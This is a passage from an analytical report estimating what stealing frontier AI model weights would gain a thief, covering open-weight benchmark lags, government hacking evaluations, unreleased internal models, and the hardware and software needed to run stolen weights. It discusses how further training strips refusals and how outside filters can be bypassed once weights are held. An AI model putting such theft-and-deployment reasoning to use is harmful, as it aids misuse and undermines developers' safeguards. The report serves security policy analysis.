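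Both versions measure how old the free model's abilities are, but the thief also needs to know how long free models will take to match the stolen one. The two periods are equal only if the open and closed frontiers improve at the same steady pace. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The newsletter extended the trend of Chinese models forward and predicted that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April release. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months.

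Forecasts like these depend heavily on the trend line. *How far behind are open models?*, a study by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, instead measures gaps that have already closed. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

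This method comes closest to measuring how long a thief's advantage would last. Someone who stole o1-preview on its release day would have stayed ahead of open-weight models on those tests for 4.3 months. The method also tends to give longer lags than the release-day method, because when an open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, the study times each one separately, including those that closed models crossed long before. One good result for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles could have added lags of five to nine months to the data.

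### General ability

Epoch AI has measured open-weight models' lag behind the frontier on the ECI twice in the past 14 months. For January 2023 to October 2025, it found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, the figures used earlier to estimate a thief's gain.

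Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, so it leaves out any that the leading companies haven't released.

DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found a much longer lag. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

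CAISI used item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model a single ability, θ, and each question a single difficulty, δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI rescaled ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given question are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

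CAISI's results on individual tests show where the difference came from. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of hard hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
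| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro was 3 to 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and 33 to 39 behind on the last three. The gaps differ partly because the mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate strong models. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, so it couldn't have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

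Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. The lag's drop from eight months to six doesn't prove that open models were catching up, because CAISI's July results include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done poorly.

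### Public tests and private ones

The WeirdML team's study used about 110 timings from nine public and eight private benchmarks. In spring 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind the frontier on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

The most likely cause is that some developers train on material resembling the public questions, or accidentally leave some of the questions in their training data. The study speculates that the gap in real work is even larger, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks, including private ones, can check.

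However, several of the study's biases could make the measured lag too long. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. ARC's semi-private questions pass through closed developers' own servers during testing. Either could raise the closed models' scores. Evaluators who want to protect private questions also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes has faults that make a model perform worse.

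The data are also thin. Most benchmarks lack scores for some important models, so the team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether the first model recorded as crossing each threshold was plausibly the first to do so. The team overruled it in some cases, always to include more data. Many of the older public scores came from the models' developers. The true difference between public and private tests is probably smaller than the study's four-month estimate, but CAISI's results and Epoch AI's warning both suggest it exists.

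Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own staff's work, such as data analysis and designing experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the comparison is rough. The gap may not matter much to some users. A commenter on the WeirdML study argued that an experienced programmer who reviews everything the model writes could get by with an open-weight model about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025.

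### Hacking

Governments have tested open-weight models most thoroughly on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

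The second kind of test was a long attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to take over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best closed model for hacking. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

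UK AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and UK AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of joint tests in July. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score counts milestones, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target.

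| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | not listed | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones, out of 10 | not listed | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Earlier that month, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 41% on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that earlier test, so scores vary a little between runs. K3 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 9 points overall, but it never reached the milestone that matters most to an attacker. A criminal who needed that milestone would have gained far more from stealing a leading closed model than the overall scores suggest.

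The comparison has limits. K3's hosting setup allowed only a few tests, and its overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. A thief who ran the weights directly would not face those safeguards either, so this is the right comparison for theft.

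The lead on this milestone was short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In Z.ai's own tests, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier. In an October experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

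On broader tests, GLM-5.3 was further behind. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an open model. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart list GPT-5.4 at 157, GPT-5.5 at 162, Mythos Preview at 165, and the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at 171, which is 11 points above GLM-5.3. They warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

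Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* derives its estimate from the same scores. The lag looks longer than UK AISI's four to seven months, but Epoch AI counted back from October, while UK AISI counted from each model's release. Counted from mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's lag would be about four to five months.

### Other reasons the estimates disagree

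The main measurements are easier to compare side by side.

| Measurement | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | best on each day | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | ECI | best on each day | 4 months |
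| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | four fields | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, spring 2026 | nine public tests | various | 4–6 months |
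| *How far behind are open models?*, spring 2026 | eight private tests | various | 8–10 months |

Kimi K3 appears twice with very different lags because the two indexes weight skills differently. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which does not adjust for how hard each test is. K3 was strong at coding and weak at hard mathematics, where it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3 looked even better on Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills and none tested hacking.

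The choice of index therefore depends on what the thief wants. Someone who wanted a coding assistant would have gained very little by stealing a model on sale in July 2026, because K3 was nearly as good. For mathematics research, the same theft might have given the thief a seven-month lead over open-weight models.

The measured gap also depends on the age of the tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so no single fixed set can properly measure all models. Once most models get nearly everything right on a test, a large difference in ability barely shows in the scores.

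Token limits could make open-weight models look worse than they are, because evaluators usually give every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. UK AISI found that 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, its network attack test, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run GLM-5.2 almost twice, or V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra tokens probably wouldn't close much of the gap, though. When UK AISI raised the limit on its short tasks to 50 million tokens, the open-weight models matched the same closed models as before. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then got stuck. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

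Evaluators may also underestimate open-weight models by not using the prompts and tools that suit them best. UK AISI made no special effort to find these for the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated the models as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. A serious attacker would put more effort into one model than a government evaluator testing a dozen, so the best open-weight model is probably a little better than these tests suggest. The attacker could improve a stolen model in the same way, though, so the gap might not shrink.

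Many of the evaluators have a stake in the answer. Developers choose which test results to publish, and DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own figures implied lags of two months or less, while CAISI found six to eight. Anthropic sells a competitor to GLM-5.3. It had also justified the restricted release of Mythos Preview by predicting that other models would soon have the same abilities, so a finding that GLM-5.3 had caught up supported its case. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, and might prefer to report a long American lead. However, its results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability match those UK AISI got on a separate set of tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the two institutes work together.

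### Whether the lag is growing

The WeirdML study found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap also rose, from three months to four, but the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one only five months.

Other measurements suggest the lag is shrinking. Raschka's release-day lags for the leading Chinese models fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a newer Artificial Analysis index.

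Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI in November 2026, five points above the previous record. There is no firm figure for the open-weight gap since then, but other scores allow an estimate. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Mantell and Stewart list at 166 on the ECI. If K3.1 Pro would also score about 166 on the ECI, it is 8 points behind Fable 5.2. But Kimi K3 appeared more than three months closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. If the estimate of 166 is too high to the same degree, K3.1 Pro would score about 162 and be 12 points behind.

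A gap of 8 to 12 points would be at least as large as the average for January to May, though the timing exaggerates it. The same method would have given a gap of 3 to 7 points the day before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The gap widens suddenly when a closed developer releases a new model and shrinks in steps as open-weight developers respond, so a single measurement can't establish a trend.

K3.1 Pro also arrived sooner than the forecasts implied. With a score of 162 to 166, it would have passed Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at 161, about seven months after that model's release. The newsletter had predicted a lag of 11 months based on the trend for China as a whole, and 8.6 months based on Moonshot's own trend.

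There is no good evidence that the lag in months is growing. On general tests it has mostly stayed between three and six months, and on hacking it probably shortened in the first half of 2026. But the frontier is now gaining more points each month. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored about 160 to 163, so the frontier rose by 11 to 14 points in the five months to November. That is 26 to 34 points a year, around twice the average rate since 2024. If that pace continues, a thief will start with a larger lead in points over the free models, even if those models stay the same number of months behind.

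Suppose a thief whose only alternative was open-weight models stole Fable 5.2 on its release day, and those models improved by 14 points a year. That is close to the rate scaling01 estimated for Moonshot and slightly below the estimate for Z.ai. An 8-point gap would be worth 2.3 point-years, the same as for the January-to-May average. A 12-point gap would take about ten months to close and be worth 5.1 point-years.

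## What stolen weights give that distillation and open models do not

A lead in ECI points measures how much better a stolen model does on benchmarks than the best free one, but not what the thief can do with the files. An API customer gets most of a frontier model's ability but no control over the model, while someone who downloads an open-weight model gets full control but less ability. A thief gets the frontier model's full ability and full control over it, and may also get a model that no customer can use.

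| | API account | Open-weight model | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier ability | yes, except where filters block answers | no | yes |
| Use without the developer's knowledge | no | yes | yes |
| Removal of refusals | rarely | yes | yes |
| Further training | limited | yes | yes |
| Full reasoning and output probabilities | mostly no | yes, from a weaker model | yes |
| Unreleased models | no | no | yes, if the thief reaches one |

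### Skills that distillation misses

A distilled model mostly learns the skills the distiller thought to ask about. Stolen weights contain everything the model learned, including skills that neither the developer nor the thief has tested. If the thief later needs help with an obscure programming language, the stolen model already has the ability, whereas a distiller would have to collect more examples from the API and train again.

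The evidence that this matters is fairly good but indirect. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept much more of its ability in contest mathematics than in graduate science. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by longer on private tests than on public ones. This fits the idea that followers copy the tested skills first, though training on the public questions would produce the same pattern.

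Small losses in accuracy also add up on long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen model gets 99.9% of steps right, a distilled copy gets 99% right, and neither can recover from a mistake. The stolen model would finish a 200-step task about 82% of the time, and the copy about 13%. On a 10-step task they would be only about 9 points apart, so a benchmark of short tasks could miss most of the difference.

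Developers also block some answers. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that stop the main model from responding when they detect likely misuse in hacking, research biology or distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at general tests, since a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain little advanced hacking. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this. Only weeks later, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks, so Chinese developers can evidently learn the skill without the blocked answers or get them elsewhere.

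### Private use

Interconnects notes that Anthropic requires data retention for Fable 5. Such records can identify people, as when Anthropic traced distillation accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Someone running stolen weights leaves no such records and has no account to lose. This advantage follows from where the model runs, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

An intelligence service might highly value the privacy of running a model itself, since its questions would reveal what it was working on. But an open-weight model offers the same privacy, so for users with something to hide, the gain from theft is the difference in ability between the stolen model and the best open-weight one.

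The thief also has to keep the model private, because selling public access would risk exposing the theft. Banerjee describes how a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then enter the passphrase into any service it suspected of running a stolen copy.

The developer can't withdraw a stolen copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

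### Safeguards

A thief who copies only the weights gets the refusals trained into the model, but not the safeguards that run outside it, such as filters, monitoring and identity checks.

Safeguards outside the model can greatly change what it will do for a customer. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes Fable 5, which the public can use, and Mythos 5, which is restricted, as two configurations of one new model (Anthropic, 2026). If both run on the same weights, as this implies, a thief who copied those weights from a server for ordinary customers would also have Mythos 5. A publicly sold model can therefore have abilities that outsiders cannot buy or distil.

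A model's refusals give little protection once someone has the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make removing them take more work. They point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified to remove safeguards. They studied models that anyone may download, but a thief has the same access to the files, so the conclusion should also apply to stolen weights.

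A thief will find it harder to add knowledge that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which leaving dangerous biology out of the training text greatly reduced what models knew about it, although an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They say it is an open question whether the same approach can work for hacking, where harmful and defensive skills overlap heavily.

Stolen weights come without effective safeguards, but so do free models, which makes this a smaller advantage for the thief than it may seem. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped government testers with attacks without any pushback. Developers' filters also fail sometimes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Theft mostly benefits criminals who need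 a skill that only the best models have and that their developers block, and it adds little for those whose plans are within reach of a free model.

### Further training and a private teacher

A thief can train the stolen model on its own data, including material it would never send to an American company, such as intelligence reports. Some developers sell limited fine-tuning through an API, but they can monitor it. Open-weight models also allow unrestricted training, so for this purpose the thief gains only a better starting point.

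A thief can also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs, including the reasoning and full probabilities that an API usually withholds. It could query the stolen model as often as its chips allowed.

No published experiment seems to compare a large model trained on a teacher's reasoning and output probabilities with one trained on API answers. The reasoning is probably worth more than the probabilities, because a distiller can make up for missing probabilities with more text. Anthropic's own practice suggests that a private teacher is valuable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model "heavily" for generating data, as well as for coding and agent work.

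Stealing the weights would save a serious developer little in API fees, since even a very large distillation campaign would probably cost only several million dollars. The developer would gain more from being free of the API's bans, filters and hidden reasoning. Only a company able to train large models could make much use of this freedom, and it would usually already have a good model of its own.

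### Models that outsiders can't query

Outsiders can't distill a model through an API if the developer doesn't offer it there. Competitors may still learn from announcements or departing staff, but only someone with access to the weights can run the model.

Epoch AI has warned that its measured lags may be too small because its index leaves out unreleased models. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased but gives it no overall score. The evidence on how far the best unreleased model is ahead of the best public one is therefore mostly scattered, and much of it comes from Anthropic.

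Mythos Preview is the case with the clearest dates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, called it the company's most capable model and reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic kept it from the general public partly because it was extremely good at getting round cybersecurity defences. Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the system card.

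A newsletter cited earlier put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI. In Epoch AI's table, the best model on sale on 7 April, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scored 150. A thief whose only alternative was a free model would have started 11 points ahead with Mythos Preview and 8 with GPT-5.4 Pro. If free models then improved by 14 points a year, those leads would add up to 4.3 and 2.3 point-years. The difference between these totals is uncertain, because Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-5.4 Pro and GLM-5.1 extend from about two and a half points below each score to more than seven above, and the Mythos Preview figure comes from a different version of the index.

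Model 2, a more recent example, appears in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to mid-July. Axios reports that the company had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions it trains for internal use. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The size of that improvement depends on the test. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi suspects that the general score understates Model 2, because Anthropic may have built it for a narrower purpose. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the research test, higher than its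 successor Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but Model 2's lead of 12.5 points is considerably larger.

By late November, Anthropic was holding back more than an experimental model. Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to passages quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei didn't say how capable these models were.

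Anthropic paused because it thought its filters weren't good enough for more capable models, and a thief would run those models with no filters.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the whole delay carried through to the finished model, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 ECI points at the usual pace of progress, or a third of what a thief initially gains by stealing a released model from a company four months ahead. Anthropic probably considers its next model's weights well worth protecting if it accepted such a loss, but we can't tell from the delay how highly it values them, because alignment was also a reason.

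The people who spoke to Mills made the strongest claims, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate hundreds of mathematical proofs, and that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. These examples are better evidence of high capability than the sources' general description, but they don't show how long a public model would take to do the same things.

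### How long an internal lead lasts

Sceptics can accept all of this and still think internal leads are usually too short to matter. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos nine weeks after announcing it, and Model 2 was about a month ahead on the general index. Competition shortens the lead further. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models' scores were close enough to count as a tie. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

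This is a good objection to the idea that a developer has a hidden model years ahead of everyone else. But even a short internal lead raises the thief's gain noticeably, because it adds to a lag that is also short. If a free model trails the public frontier by four months, stealing a released model is worth 0.78 point-years. An internal lead of 1.5 points, like Model 2's, raises that to 1.4. The lead also reduces the share of the gain lost to delay. A thief who needed two months to get the model running would gain 0.19 point-years from the released model and 0.53 from the internal one.

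General scores may also understate a model's lead in the skills a thief wants. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of past trends at exploit development, although rivals nearly matched its general ability within weeks. A thief who wanted the model for exploit development would have gained far more than its lead in ECI scores implies.

The evidence for short leads is also several months older than the accounts from Mills' sources, who were describing the situation in November. The nine-week Mythos delay ended in June, and the figures for Model 2 run to mid-July. The public frontier rose by 11 to 14 points between June and November, so the internal frontier may well have changed too. But employees who want their companies to slow down have a reason to stress how powerful the models are, and some of them may be comparing a new internal model with a public one that is about to be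 replaced.

Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Most estimates of the public lag on general tests are between three and six months. If Amodei was counting internal models, the difference might reflect how much they add to the lead, but he doesn't say whether he was. At 14 points a year, a lead of 6 months would be worth 1.75 point-years to a thief, and a lead of 12 months would be worth 7. Because Amodei was describing the upper end of the range, 7 should be near the most a thief could expect under those assumptions.

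### When holding models back makes theft more valuable

If developers kept their models internal for longer, the thief's lead might grow, but not necessarily by the full length of the delay. The formula for a thief's gain adds the delay to the lag, which assumes that followers always stay the same number of months behind the public frontier. This is reasonable if they learn mainly from public models. But a follower that made all its progress independently would keep improving during the delay, so its distance from the hidden frontier wouldn't change.

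Suppose all the leading developers stop releasing models when the best follower is four months behind. Their internal models keep improving by 14 points a year, and a thief steals the best one a year later. The thief's gain depends on how fast the follower improves without new models to learn from.

| Follower's progress per year | Thief's lead after one year | Time for the follower to catch up | Total gain |
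|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points (no dependence on releases) | 4.7 points | 4 months | 0.78 point-years |
| 10.5 points | 8.2 points | 9 months | 3.2 point-years |
| 7 points | 11.7 points | 20 months | 9.7 point-years |

A year without releases would make theft about 12 times as valuable if losing access halved the followers' pace, and no more valuable if it didn't slow them. It isn't clear from the evidence on distillation which row is closest to the truth. DeepSeek's development of R1 suggests that a good follower can do much of the work itself, but the scale of Alibaba's and MiniMax's campaigns suggests that some depend more on answers from other companies' models.

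If only one company held back, the effect would be much smaller. Distillers shut out of Anthropic's newest model could use OpenAI's, and they could still learn from an announcement that a new ability was possible, as happened with o1. The effect would be larger if several companies held back together, which is more likely than it was a year ago. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability, though OpenAI has since released the model. Some insiders told Mills that the best models should stay inside the companies and that outsiders should use them only through products for business, science and mathematics. Distillers could still collect some answers from such products, but probably too narrow a range to copy the whole model.

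Anthropic responded to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and this is also true of theft. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from distilling it, but intruders can still steal its weights. Their alternatives to theft are also worse, because they can't distill the model instead.

### What would measure the gap

The simplest useful measure of the gain would be the difference, on a given day, between the best model inside a company and the best model on sale anywhere, using the same tests and the same budget. Comparing the internal model only with the company's own public models would overstate the gain, because a thief or distiller could use a rival's model instead.

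Independent evaluators could do this at Anthropic. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have people inside the company with employee-like access to its models. They could publish the difference without describing the internal model or how Anthropic built it. Developers could also publish the date on which staff first used each released model. These dates would show how long past internal leads lasted and reveal little about future products.

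General benchmarks probably wouldn't be enough. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities. The evaluators would need harder tests, with separate scores for hacking, long tasks and AI research, because Model 2's lead differed so much between the two measures thezvi compared. Even then, a company might reasonably object to publishing a large lead, since thieves would learn which developer had the most to steal.

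Public scores could provide some evidence of whether followers depend on the leading developers, without the companies' cooperation. If the leading developers all stopped releasing new models, followers that depended on them would slow down or stall, while the others would reach the last public model's level in about four months and then pass it. A pause by Anthropic alone is a weak test, because other companies are still selling strong models.

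## Running a stolen model and using it for AI research

A thief who has copied a model's weights still needs chips, software and staff to run it. These cost little for one working copy but a great deal for a large research programme. The difference matters because AI research is the only use from which a thief might keep some of the gain after open-weight models catch up.

### Chips, software and staff

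AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic the models require. An accelerator works quickly only on weights in its own fast memory, so the model's size sets the minimum number of chips. Closed developers keep their models' sizes secret, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, can serve as a stand-in. At one byte each, its weights would take up 2,800 gigabytes and fill about 15 Nvidia B200 chips, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each. That would leave almost no room for the intermediate results that the software stores in the same memory for every conversation.

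Moonshot published K3 in a more compact format that uses about half a byte per weight. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes. Spheron (2026), another cloud company, points out that this is about 25 gigabytes too large for eight B200s, which hold 1,536 gigabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives the minimum as 16 B200s or eight of the newer B300s, which hold 288 gigabytes each.

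Renting that much hardware isn't expensive. In November 2026 Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s, or about $470,000 a year. That was a spot price, which is discounted because the vendor can take the capacity back. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour.

Frontier models may be smaller or larger than K3. According to scaling01, the chief executive of the coding company Cursor said that Opus and GPT models were similar in size to its own 1.5-trillion-weight model, and Anthropic's Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion weights. The table shows how many 192-gigabyte chips are needed to hold the weights alone.

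| Model size | At one byte per weight | At K3's compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion weights | 8 chips | 5 chips |
| 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi K3) | 15 chips | 9 chips |
| 10 trillion weights | 53 chips | 30 chips |

The software can be harder to get than the chips. According to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the rival program SGLang, K3's predecessor resembled models that SGLang already ran well, but K3 is unconventional in several ways. Most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing record, so vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program reuses work when two requests begin with the same text. Prompts for K3 must also follow an exact format, which a special program assembles.

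vLLM's developers had help with this. Moonshot published fast code for the new layers, an outside volunteer improved it, and the integration work began before the weights came out. Someone with a stolen model of unfamiliar design would have to do such work alone and in secret, unless the thief had also taken the developer's own serving code.

Once the software exists, running the model is fairly easy. Hyperstack's copy was answering requests eleven minutes after the company started the programs. A user's report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running K3 on half as many H200 chips as the recipe in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses. A couple of good engineers could probably run a stolen model if they had working code. Without it, the thief would need specialists who can write low-level software for the chips.

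Further training is also possible on modest hardware. LMSYS reports that a 12-hour run of reinforcement learning on K3 raised its score on a mathematics contest from 43.3% to 76.7%, using the same chips to train the model and generate its attempts. The starting score is low for such a strong model, probably because of the test conditions.

### Why a stolen model is hard to sell

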